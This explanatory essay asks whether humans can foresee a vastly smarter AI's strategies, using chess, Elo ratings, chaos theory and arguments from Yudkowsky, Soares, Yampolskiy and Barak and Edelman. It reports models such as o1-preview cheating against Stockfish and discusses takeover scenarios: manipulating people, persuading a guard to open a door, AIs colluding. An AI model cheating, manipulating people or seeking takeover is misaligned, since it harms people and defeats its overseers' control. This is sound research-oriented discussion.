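# Can humans anticipate the strategies of a vastly more capable AI, and how should they plan when they cannot?

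## What it means to anticipate a more capable planner

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into wide use in 2014. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* adopts Bostrom's division into speed superintelligence, which thinks faster than humans; collective superintelligence, which combines many smaller intellects that jointly outperform anything that now exists; and quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Present AI systems surpass people at some tasks and fall short at others, so nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. Preparing for one therefore means reasoning about its behaviour in advance. People disagree about how far humans can anticipate its strategies, and about how they should plan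 if they cannot.

Sotala borrows a definition from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, under which an agent is more intelligent the better it can reach its goals across many different settings. An agent can meet this definition without consciousness or feeling. "Planner" is often the better word, because what matters in this debate is how well the agent works out which actions will further its goals.

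A capability gap is how much better one planner is than another at reaching its goals in a given domain. The same two planners can be equals in one domain and badly mismatched in another. An adult who knows how to play noughts and crosses perfectly can draw every game, even against a superintelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, makes the general point that superhuman play is impossible where a domain is so simple and closed that people already know the best moves.

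### Moves, strategies and outcomes

Anticipating a planner can mean predicting its moves, its strategy, or the outcome. A move is a single action, a strategy is the plan that links actions together, and an outcome is the state of affairs those actions bring about.

Someone can predict the outcome of a plan without being able to predict its steps. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a visitor to an unfamiliar city getting a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor has no idea whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but is confident of reaching the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of the city and every turn were different.

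In the driving example, strategy lies between the individual turns and the arrival. Suppose the friend plans to avoid the centre by taking the ring road. A visitor who has noticed that it is rush hour might guess this and still be unable to name the next turn. Conversely, a one-way street can make the next turn obvious to a passenger who knows nothing of the route. Predicting one level correctly does not guarantee predicting the level above or below it.

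To predict the arrival, Yudkowsky says, the visitor needs to know that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. These are all facts about the driver, so the visitor can make the prediction without knowing the streets. If the visitor is wrong about any of them, the prediction is no longer justified.

Outcomes are easier to predict than moves partly because people describe outcomes much more loosely. "We will reach the airport" covers arrival at any door of any terminal, at any minute before the flight closes. The visitor could not have predicted the exact parking bay any better than the turns. Similarly, a forecast that an AI "will succeed" may leave out nearly everything a person would want to know about the success.

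### Why a strategy might be unpredictable

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), written long before chess computers could beat the best humans, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict such a computer's next move. One can follow its program line by line, which he called the design stance, or trace the physical events inside it, which he called the physical stance. One can also work out the most rational move, given the computer's goals and information, and expect the computer to make it. Dennett called this the intentional stance and thought it was already the only manageable method for the best programs of the day.

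People also use this method to predict one another, and Dennett acknowledged that it can fail. The predictor may not know the machine's goals or information. The goals may not determine a single best move. Or the predictor may be worse than the machine at finding the best move.

Two of these failures reappear in the debate about superintelligence. The planner may be smarter than the predictor, or its goals may be unknown. In the first case, by Vinge's principle, you cannot reliably predict the planner's exact actions, because if you could, you would be as smart as it is. The world in which the planner acts may also be chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start grow so fast, as in the weather, that detailed prediction soon fails.

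The drive to the airport shows how these differ. When the driver merely knows the city better than the passenger, the passenger may not be able to predict the route, but the driver could explain it, and the passenger can still predict the arrival. If a water main bursts, which neither of them could have foreseen however skilled the driver, the arrival itself is in doubt. When the driver's goal is unknown, as when the passenger has got into a stranger's car, the passenger may have the best driver in the city and still not know where the journey will end. Greater skill only makes the driver more likely to reach that unknown destination.

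In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that knowing an AI is very capable lets us infer a good deal about its beliefs but little about its goals. They note that minds which predict the world extremely well will tend to make similar predictions, because those predictions are all checked against the same world, but that minds which are extremely good at steering events need not steer toward the same outcome.

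These difficulties also have different remedies. Research into how an AI formed its goals, or into the mechanism that carries them, might reduce uncertainty about what it is aiming for, but would not make the weather any more predictable. Where the difficulty is the capability gap, even perfect knowledge of the AI's goals would not let a weaker planner work out its next move. Evidence also has to be sorted by which difficulty it concerns. A long record of failed economic forecasts, for instance, bears on how chaotic the world is and hardly at all on what an AI would want.

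The main positions in the debate rest on different reasons from this list. Some people argue from the capability gap that a superintelligence's moves are unpredictable but its success is not, though they need some grasp of its goals to say what success would be. Others argue that no mind can plan far ahead because of chaos, which would limit the AI along with everyone else. A third group expects the AI's strategies to be recognisable whatever it wants, because physical and strategic constraints leave any planner with a limited set of good options. This argument mainly addresses the problem of unknown goals. These positions can conflict in particular cases, but each could be right about its own source of uncertainty.

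### How a chess program chooses a move

Chess has been the standard test case since before Dennett. The goal is known, nothing happens by chance, and both players can see the whole board, so the capability gap is almost the only difficulty left in anticipating a stronger player.

A chess program searches a game tree. The current position is the trunk, every legal move is a branch, every reply to that move is a smaller branch, and so on until the game ends. The tree grows too quickly for any computer to follow every line of play to the end. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 900 lines. Three moves by each side give 729 million, and five give about 590 trillion.

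The mathematician Claude Shannon set out the way round this in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), which still describes the outline of many programs. His machine stops searching after a certain number of moves and evaluates the position it has reached, giving it a numerical value based on such things as the pieces each side has left. It then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side will choose the move that is best for itself.

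To see how the backward step works, suppose that move A allows two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and −5 to the program, while move B allows two replies worth +1 and 0. The opponent chooses the reply and would pick the one that is worse for the program. Move A is therefore worth −5, even though it could lead to the best position, and move B is worth 0, so the program plays B. Computer scientists call this rule minimax.

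In the example, a program that has already found B to be worth 0 can reject A if the first reply it examines is worth −5, because further replies cannot raise A's value. If the program examines moves in the ideal order, this shortcut, called alpha–beta pruning, reduces the 590 trillion lines to about 24 million. Shannon also distinguished programs that examine every continuation to a fixed depth from programs that pursue only the promising ones, and chess programmers have weighed the two approaches ever since.

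Stockfish, a free chess program that regularly wins the computer championships, combines search with a learned evaluation of positions. Until 2020, its evaluation was a formula that experts wrote by hand from chess concepts. The developers then added a small neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions (Stockfish, *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*). The program still searches, using the network's evaluations to compare positions. The release notes for version 18 report a speed of more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware and describe the program as stronger than any human even on old machines.

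That speed explains why Dennett's design stance helps so little. Stockfish's code is public, and in principle anyone could predict its next move by following the code by hand. But a person who examined one position per second, without sleep, would need almost sixteen years to repeat a single second of the search. The programmers know precisely how the program selects a move, but they have no quick way to find out which move it will select.

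### Elo ratings as a measure of the gap

Chess players also have a good measure of the capability gap. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a system that gives each player a number and adjusts it after every game, according to whether the player did better or worse than the ratings had implied. If *d* is the difference between two players' ratings, the stronger player's expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

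A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so the expected score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. Equal players have *d* = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. A player with a 200-point rating lead has an expected score of about 0.76 (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026, *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*).

With a lead of 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. *Elo Uncovered* (2023), a paper on using these ratings for language models, expresses the same lead as odds of 10 to 1. With a lead of 800 points, the exponent is −2 and the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so the expected score approaches 1 but never reaches it.

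An expected score is an average, and different records can produce it. Over a hundred games, 0.91 might mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. A weaker player who needs only to avoid losing would succeed in 9 games under the first record and 18 under the second. Even a player who is 500 or 600 points ahead should probably expect to give up at least one draw in a match of ten or twenty games, according to ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*.

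The formula contains nothing about openings, plans or positions. As in the airport case, someone can predict the outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. Here, a person who has never learned how a knight moves can enter two ratings and get a reasonably accurate numerical forecast of the result.

One caution in applying this idea beyond chess is that Elo ratings are relative, so a rating gap can stay the same while everyone improves. Ben-Moshe and Genesove studied 3.9 million tournament games from before and after 2020, when engines with neural networks became freely available. The share of draws rose from about 24 to 28 percent, as one would expect if players had become stronger, since strong players draw more often. The distribution of ratings barely changed. The two economists had no data on the moves or on who used an engine, but they read the pattern as consistent with an improvement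 across all levels. If AI tools make humans better planners, the gap between those humans and the most capable AI will shrink only if the humans improve faster than the AI does.

The other caution is that a rating depends on many games under fixed rules with an agreed result. Stockfish's developers could report that version 19 gained up to 44 points on version 18, an expected score of about 0.56, because they can have the two versions play each other as often as they like. Nobody can rate a contest between humanity and a superintelligence this way, because it might happen only once and no one could list the legal moves beforehand. Calling an AI "800 points ahead" in politics or war is therefore a metaphor, and it does not imply an expected score of 0.99.

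### Why prediction does not settle planning

People may still be able to plan for an AI whose strategy they cannot foresee, since they often plan for things they cannot predict in ordinary life. A visitor who cannot predict a single turn on the route can still leave an hour early. Householders fit locks and buy insurance without knowing whether a burglar will come or how one would try to get in.

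A correct prediction can also be useless. A beginner playing Stockfish is nearly certain of losing, but knowing this does not improve any of the beginner's moves. It is a good reason to decline the game or refuse to bet on winning, but only for someone who still has that choice. How people should plan depends on their options, how burdensome precautions are, and how bad a mistake would be. Two people could agree completely about how predictable a superintelligence is and still disagree about what to do, because one thinks a precaution would be a minor burden and the other thinks it would be disastrous.

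People can plan in three ways without forecasting the AI's strategy. Robustness means choosing plans that work acceptably well across many possible futures or attacks. Dispersal means spreading out people, power or systems so that no single failure or attack reaches all of them. Cooperation means setting up agreements so that each party does better by keeping them than by fighting or defecting. All three still require some prediction. A robust plan is only as good as the range of futures its designers considered, and dispersal fails against an opponent who can reach every part at once. Cooperation may require the most prediction, since nobody can offer an AI a worthwhile bargain without some idea of what it wants.

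## The view that outcomes are predictable but moves are not

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge never wrote the sequel he considered important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. In a passage that Arbital quotes, he recalls that he once tried something similar and that the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

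A writer can easily say that a character is a genius and wins, but can't give the character a better plan than the writer can think of. The writer can make the character look brilliant by spending a month on a decision the character makes in a second, or by arranging the plot so that the plan works. Neither method is evidence of what a real genius would do.

Vinge concluded that once such minds exist, extrapolation will fail and humans will no longer be able to understand the world. Yudkowsky and the other Arbital contributors accept his point about plans but reject this larger conclusion. They describe what they call Vingean uncertainty, in which people become less sure of a smarter agent's next move but more sure of the outcome.

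### Copying Deep Blue

The argument about moves, known as Vinge's principle, is usually illustrated with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's move, you could play that move yourself in every position and be at least as strong as Deep Blue. Since you are not that strong, you cannot always predict its move.

In chess, anyone who can predict a player's move could make the same move in that position, because making a move only requires choosing it. In other fields, acting can also take resources that the predictor lacks. A general may foresee that the enemy will bridge a river but have no engineers to build a bridge. Similarly, someone who could foresee every decision of a superintelligence would match it as a planner but might still lack its factories.

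The word "always" also matters, because some of a stronger player's moves are easy to predict. When a king is in check and has one legal move, anyone who knows the rules can predict it, and a beginner can often predict that a strong player who has just lost a queen will take one back. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) suggests how often such predictions might succeed. It compared human players' moves with those chosen by Leela, a chess engine that uses a neural network. One strong version chose the same move as the human 40 percent of the time, whether the human's rating was 1100, 1500 or 1900. If those players had guessed that the engine would choose the same move they did, they would have been right about four times in ten.

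The Elo formula gives a player rated 1900 an expected score of about 0.99 against a player rated 1100, yet the two agreed with Leela equally often. The difference in their strength must come largely from how bad their moves are in the other 60 percent of positions, where they differ from the engine. Even someone who guessed right 95 percent of the time would have only about a 13 percent chance of getting through 40 moves without an error, and one error can lose a game.

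Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play, and to predictions made without a machine's help. A commenter on the entry objected that a person could work through all of Deep Blue's computations on paper, and doubted that a machine is more intelligent merely because it searches faster. As with Stockfish, working by hand would take far too long to be useful, but a person with a second computer and a copy of the program could predict its moves in time. Vinge's principle is about what a weaker mind can do alone in the time available, and people facing a powerful AI would probably have computers of their own.

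### RandomBlue

Vinge's principle also allows forecasts in the form of probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 5 percent chance happen 5 percent of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves on each turn and you give each a 5 percent chance. Over 40 turns you make 800 forecasts, and exactly 40, or 5 percent, come true. You are certain to be well calibrated even if you know only the rules of chess.

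This kind of calibration is easy to achieve. In the comments on *Expected Creative Surprises*, a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, one reader pointed out that a person who always forecasts 50–50 for a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time also passes the test. A weaker player still cannot put nearly all the probability on one move, turn after turn, and be right.

Arbital then describes a second machine, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would give to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. If you give every legal move 5 percent, RandomBlue is equally likely to play any of them, and almost anyone can beat it. You therefore assign the same probabilities to each machine's next move, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

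You can sometimes predict the result of a chess game without predicting the moves, even though the moves determine the result. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the rules of chess fix a vast structure of possible games, most of which no player has worked out. A stronger player knows more about that structure. When you forecast your opponent's next move, you can use only what you know about the structure, but when you forecast the result, you can also use the fact that your opponent knows more.

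The difference is clearest when a machine makes an unexpected move. Suppose you now give 62 percent to an obvious recapture, move *x*, and 2 percent to each of the other 19 moves. The machine instead plays *z*, one of the 19, which you thought would leave it with a 40 percent chance of winning, compared with 70 percent after *x*.

If the machine is Deep Blue, it has compared the moves and chosen the one with the highest estimated chance of winning. Write EU[*x*] for its estimate after *x* and EU[*z*] for its estimate after *z*. Its choice tells you that:

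EU[*z*] > EU[*x*]

Probably, *z* is much better than you thought, and you should expect to lose sooner. Perhaps *x* is worse than you thought because the recapture runs into a trap you missed, but that alone would not explain why your opponent chose *z* over the other 18 moves.

If the machine is RandomBlue, it picked *z* at random, with a one-in-fifty chance, without comparing it to other moves. Your estimate of 40 percent therefore stands, and you are better off than if the machine had recaptured, whereas the same surprising move from Deep Blue would be bad news.

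If you do not know which machine is playing, seeing *z* does not help you find out, because you gave it a 2 percent chance from either one. You need other evidence, such as a record of past games or how this one develops. Similarly, a strange action by an AI of unknown ability might be a blunder or a very good idea, and you cannot tell which from its strangeness alone.

### What a forecast of the outcome requires

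In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considered a chess game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves and would have guessed the same move for either in any position. His belief that Kasparov was better affected only his prediction of the outcome, in which he gave Kasparov a higher probability of winning.

Such a forecast depends on knowing the player's goal. The rules of chess set that goal, but elsewhere an observer may have to infer it. Arbital suggests finding a compact description of what an agent's past actions have brought about and expecting more of the same. This works only to the extent that the agent's record distinguishes between possible goals. A program that has won a hundred games while capturing every piece it could may be aiming at checkmate or at captures, and an observer can tell which only when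 the winning move is a sacrifice.

The player must also be better in the domain. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, but it lost its first match against Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch a year later by only 3½–2½. A confident forecast for either match would have been unwise. But a player does not have to be better at every part of a game. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes constructed positions in which Stockfish overvalues an advantage in pieces that never turns into a win, though it beats any human over a whole game. In such a position, EU[*z*] is wrong, and a surprising move may not be bad news.

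Finally, winning must be possible. No player can beat perfect play at noughts and crosses, and even in chess, Stockfish would lose to a competent amateur if it had only a king against a king and queen.

### Domains too rich to list

Yudkowsky and others call a domain "rich" when people cannot rely on knowing the best play, as they can in noughts and crosses. *Rich domain*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, defines a domain as rich to the extent that its possibilities are too many and too irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and its known workings do not let them easily prove that some event or goal is impossible. Its examples run in order from noughts and crosses, chess and Go, all treated as pure logic, to noughts and crosses played in the real world, the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole.

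Noughts and crosses played by real people comes after Go in that list because real players can act outside the rules. *Logical game* describes "logical chess" as a universe that contains only the board and two players, with the rules as its laws of physics. That game is far too large to search completely, but anyone can be certain that a bishop will stay on squares of one colour. In a real game, someone can pick the bishop up and put it on a square of the other colour. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds that a player could annoy the opponent, bribe the referee or sabotage the cameras.

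AI models have already gone outside the rules in this way. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports on a study in which AI models played against Stockfish. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1-preview, cheated by getting help from Stockfish itself. A list of legal moves would not have included what these models did.

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a powerful chess program, which is uncontainable to a novice on the board, though the novice knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses Vinge's principle to argue that an agent that outperforms humans in a rich domain will very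 probably be uncontainable there.

In a stronger form of uncontainability, people would not recognise the winning strategy even if they saw it. Yudkowsky's example is an eleventh-century householder who wants a cool house. The householder could understand running river water over the walls, but would not understand a drawing of an air conditioner without knowing the physics that explains it.

Arbital collects arguments on how common this stronger form would be. People have often found surprising ways to manipulate one another, which suggests that more remain to be found. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, though they belonged to the same species, and it would be a coincidence if the present generation were the first to know all the important laws. But some domains look well understood. Chemists have good reason to think that no intelligence, however great,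 could turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents.

People cannot easily put an upper limit on what an AI might achieve in a domain they understand poorly, but this alone is not a reason to expect it to achieve a great deal. The eleventh-century householder could not have ruled out a machine for cooling houses, but had no grounds for expecting one. Yudkowsky notes that an AI could also be hard to predict because it searches among options that humans find hard to think about, even though it might be less competent than humans overall.

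### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presents Vinge's principle as an impossibility result and argues for it by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

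This is the same argument as the Deep Blue one, applied beyond chess, and it has the same limits. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still predict better than chance, and *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists the published version under a title that refers to "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent". A person who foresaw nine decisions in ten would not contradict the proof. An organisation that used thousands of staff and its own AI systems to foresee every decision would not contradict it either, because the definition compares the superintelligence with individual people.

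The proof also doesn't measure how unpredictable a particular AI would be. Yampolskiy suggests measuring this by how much an observer's beliefs change after seeing what the AI does, and proposes a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. RandomBlue is a counterexample, since it has no intelligence of its own but its moves are as hard to predict as Deep Blue's.

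Two thinkers whom Yampolskiy quotes doubted that the future after superintelligence would be unknowable. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thought its makers' values might indicate what it would build there. The physicist Michael Nielsen thought people could at least use the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. Both could be right even if Yampolskiy's proof is correct, because the proof is about individual decisions and they were predicting large-scale results and limits.

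Yampolskiy also concludes that completely safe AI will always be impossible, but this does not follow from the proof alone. The operator of a chess server can guarantee that Stockfish will never make an illegal move in games there, without predicting any of its legal moves, because the server rejects illegal ones. A similar guarantee for an AI acting in the world would require a complete list of the harmful things it could do, and the world may be too complex for anyone to write one. The case for Yampolskiy's conclusion therefore depends more on how complex the domain is than on how smart the AI is.

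### The chess argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares bring this reasoning to a general audience in their 2025 book, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone and that governments should therefore stop its development. On the book's website, they write that they could not predict Stockfish 17's moves but could easily predict who would win. They expect the same to be true of AIs that steer events in the real world.

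Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* quotes a distinction between hard and easy predictions from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is hard to predict when a technology will arrive. They argue that it is relatively easy to predict that someone will eventually build a thing that physics allows, and to predict what would happen to humanity if someone built a superintelligence soon. In their story of an AI takeover, the AI tries several tactics at each stage, and it does not matter which of them succeeds. Mowshowitz agrees that people can predict that a superintelligence would win without knowing how, just as a chess player can expect to lose without knowing which moves will bring defeat, though he would add "probably" to the claim that everyone dies.

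This is a fair answer to a critic who finds one step of the story implausible. A beginner who shows that one particular attack by Stockfish would fail has not shown that Stockfish will lose. But people know that Stockfish has some winning line because it has repeatedly beaten strong players. A superintelligence has no such record against humanity, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to establish its superiority some other way. They compare the contest to a battle between a cavalry regiment of 1825 and a modern army.

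Chess players also know each other's goal, and the rules make one player's win the other's loss. With an AI, even certainty that it would get what it wanted would not establish that people would lose. Yudkowsky and Soares think the preferences of a mature AI would be practically impossible to predict, so their forecast that humanity would lose needs a further claim, that for nearly any goal an AI might have, humans would be in the way or made of useful material. That claim draws on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means.

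Several reviewers rejected the comparison with chess. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* points out that both chess players see the whole board, that the rules are simple enough for an engine to look many moves ahead, and that the sides start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. Governments and companies, by contrast, would start with far more resources than a rogue AI. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that better security might have stopped the AI at each obstacle in the book's story.

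These differences do not all favour humanity. Hidden information and complicated rules would make the AI's plans less reliable, but they would also leave room for moves its opponents had never thought of. Unequal starting resources are a stronger objection to the claim that the outcome is predictable, because they directly affect whether the AI could win.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticizes the definition of intelligence as predicting and steering the world. The review argues that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that steering requires memory, feedback, lasting goals and some means of acting. The distinction is sound, and it implies that an AI could not win anything through skill at prediction alone. But it is less reassuring about the systems that developers now build to pursue goals and take actions, which the review also acknowledges.

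Understanding AI has another answer to the chess argument: a person can run a copy of the engine, play whatever it recommends, and have about an even chance of winning. The relevant contest would then be between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best. This answer relies on the exception for machine help that Arbital allows in Vinge's principle. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep the other AIs on their side, and that the AIs might collude. Kraus thinks that alignment, meaning getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, might be easier than they suppose and need not be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. Stockfish will find good moves for whoever runs it, but whether a powerful AI would do the same depends on its goals, so the disagreement is again about how well people can know an AI's goals.

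### Whether a winning strategy would look clever

In *The way AGI wins could look very stupid*, Christopher King (2023) argued that a superintelligence might win with unimpressive moves. People who accept that they cannot predict its moves may still expect them to involve some advanced technology, such as nanorobots. King noted that chess computers became superhuman even though they valued the pieces much as people had since the eighteenth century, found no new openings and played ugly moves. By analogy, an AI might take over through a plan that nobody had tried because it seemed idiotic. King's example begins with a telephone call offering free mayonnaise and ends with the recipient in a cult, breaking into a military armoury in Mexico.

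King reasons that the AI's strategy will probably look stupid to humans, because so many possible strategies do. But most strategies that look stupid also fail, so their number is weak evidence of what the successful ones look like.

One commenter replied that early engines played ugly moves because of their limitations and won because humans could not match their calculation. Later programs such as AlphaZero play games that people find beautiful. On this view, an AI only somewhat better than humans might win by executing ordinary plans with superhuman skill, and its strategies would look neither stupid nor incomprehensible.

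Other commenters expected strategies to become stranger as ability increases. One cited endgame tablebases, databases of perfect play for chess positions with few pieces, which include a forced checkmate that takes 262 moves. Another cited speedruns, in which players finish a video game as fast as possible, often by doing things that look senseless to a casual player. A third pointed out that speedrunners usually develop such tricks through many attempts on an exact copy of the game. A takeover plan that relied on exploiting quirks of human behaviour would need similar practice. An AI would have to practise on a very accurate simulation of people or on real people, who might notice.

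## The view that limits on foresight hold for every planner

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to get what it wants even if nobody can foresee how. Other writers doubt that greater intelligence would bring so much success. They argue that the world itself limits how far ahead anyone can plan, and that a superintelligence would face the same limit as people.

Sotala traces this argument to the AI researchers Monica Anderson (2010) and Neil Lawrence (2016). In Sotala's summary, a planner who looks further ahead has to consider exponentially more possibilities, and errors in the planner's picture of the world grow along the way. Beyond a certain point, seeing slightly further would take vastly more resources, so extra intelligence would be of limited use.

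Chess programs have to deal with the growth in possibilities but not the growth in errors. Stockfish is given the exact position, so faster computers and better search are enough to improve its play. Errors are harder to overcome, because longer thinking cannot make up for missing measurements.

### How fast errors grow in pinball

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) imagine an AI with unlimited computing power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue that even this AI could not make detailed predictions about a chaotic system for long, because small errors grow exponentially.

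Heninger (2023) calculated how soon predictions fail in a simplified game of pinball. Three disks of radius *R* stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, with a gap of at least *L* between any two. The player launches a ball and wants it to keep bouncing among the disks. Nothing in the game is random, and anyone with a straightedge and compass could trace the path of a perfectly aimed ball.

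Suppose that the aim is slightly off. Let *b* be the distance by which the ball's path would pass to one side of the first disk's centre, and let *db* be a small error in *b*. Let θ be the angle between the ball's path and the line from the disk's centre to the point of impact. Then *b* = *R* sin θ, and the error in the angle is:

dθ = db / (R cos θ)

The ball leaves at the same angle on the other side of that line, so an error of dθ in the angle becomes an error of 2dθ in the direction of travel. The ball then covers a distance of at least *L* before it reaches the next disk. By that time, the error in its position has grown to at least:

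L × 2dθ = 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db

The last step holds because cos θ is never greater than 1. Heninger takes *R* as 2 cm and *L* as 5 cm, so 2*L*/*R* equals 5. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5, and after *N* bounces the error is at least 5^N times its starting size.

An atom is about 10^−10 metres across. Twelve bounces multiply an error of that size by 5^12, or about 244 million, which makes it 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the next disk in the centre might miss it. Nobody can avoid this by aiming more precisely than an atom's width, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more tightly would make its velocity less certain, and the prediction would fail after about as many bounces.

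The same formula gives the value of better instruments. The number of bounces before an initial error grows to 2 cm is at most log(2 cm / initial error) / log 5:

| Initial error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom's width) | 11.9 |

The precision in each row is a thousand times greater than in the row above, but each improvement adds only about four predictable bounces. Heninger and Johnson call this a logarithmic return. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with better cameras and a more finely machined table might well predict the eighth bounce when people could not, but it would still fail at around the twelfth.

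A foresight horizon is the time or number of steps beyond which a detailed prediction is no better than a simple rule of thumb. In pinball, which Heninger chose to illustrate a low ceiling on foresight, the horizon is about 12 bounces for the best possible player and three or four for someone who can aim to a tenth of a millimetre. Even in this game, the best player could predict about three times as far ahead as the ordinary one.

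### What chaos leaves predictable

Heninger and Johnson put the horizon for weather forecasts at about ten days. Beyond that, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. That guess is still useful, because we can expect from past records that Madrid will have a dry month next July, even though we can't predict whether it will rain on a given day.

This is typical of simple chaotic systems, whose statistics can be predicted even though individual events cannot. Heninger and Johnson add that in more complicated systems the statistics can also change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. A superintelligence might find patterns there that people have missed, but it could not recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

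Human affairs may be harder to predict than the weather. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* points out that carrying an umbrella does not stop the rain, whereas governments and companies react to one another's moves. An AI that acted on a stock market forecast, for instance, would change the prices it had predicted.

People may also be partly chaotic. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), part of the same investigation as Heninger's pinball calculation, reports that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with errors usually growing on a timescale of under a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the best possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. In that case, an AI could not test a thousand sentences on a simulated guard to find the one that would make the real guard open the door.

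It is unclear how much of human behaviour this limit covers, since even on the page's account people are often predictable. The limit also doesn't rule out ordinary manipulation. A fraudster can try what usually works, watch the victim's face and change his story without simulating anyone's neurons.

Chaos most undermines plans that depend on a long chain of exact effects. AI Impacts describes a story in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. This sets off a series of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories able to kill everyone. Somewhere in such a chain, one event would depend on a chaotic system, and no intelligence could predict what happened next. But AI Impacts also says that few people who worry about AI base their case on this story.

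### Barak and Edelman's case against the master strategist

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman apply the idea of a foresight horizon to a contest between humanity and AI. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical and creative fields, including hacking and parts of science, but deny that it will take over the world with strategies too deep for people to understand. They note that the essay is closer to Barak's views than to Edelman's.

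They first divide goals into short-term and long-term ones. A goal is short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design, a piece of software or a choice of shares to hold for a week. With long-term goals, such as raising a company's value over ten years or taking over the world, nobody can judge a strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. An AI with short-term goals can still act in the world, for example by driving a car.

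A takeover by AI would then require two things. First, someone must build a powerful AI that has long-term goals, which Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument. Second, AIs with long-term goals must be far more useful than AIs without them in several important fields. This is necessary because the AI would face people who by then have powerful short-term AIs to write their software, guard their networks and design their weapons.

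Barak and Edelman doubt that long-term AIs would have such an advantage, mainly because of the foresight horizon. They expect skill to help a lot over medium time spans, where prediction is difficult but possible. Over longer spans, they expect even the most sophisticated forecaster to do no better than a simple rule of thumb, which a person can also use. They argue that economies and societies resemble chaotic systems in their sensitivity to small differences, but don't claim that they meet the mathematical definition of chaos.

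Their thought experiment compares a company run by an AI chief executive with one run by a human who has AI engineers and advisers. The advisers can propose a decision and explain how it would help, for example that selling a product at a loss will win market share. The AI chief executive is supposed to do better through strategies that nobody can explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because there is an answer to every possible reply. A board would have to follow such a strategy blindly for years before seeing any benefit.

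Barak and Edelman also note that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Discovering quantum mechanics took several scientific revolutions, but undergraduates now learn it. So if the AI chief executive can explain its strategy, the human's advisers could find and explain a similar one. If the strategy is inexplicable because it depends on a vast tree of moves and replies, unpredictable events will probably disrupt it.

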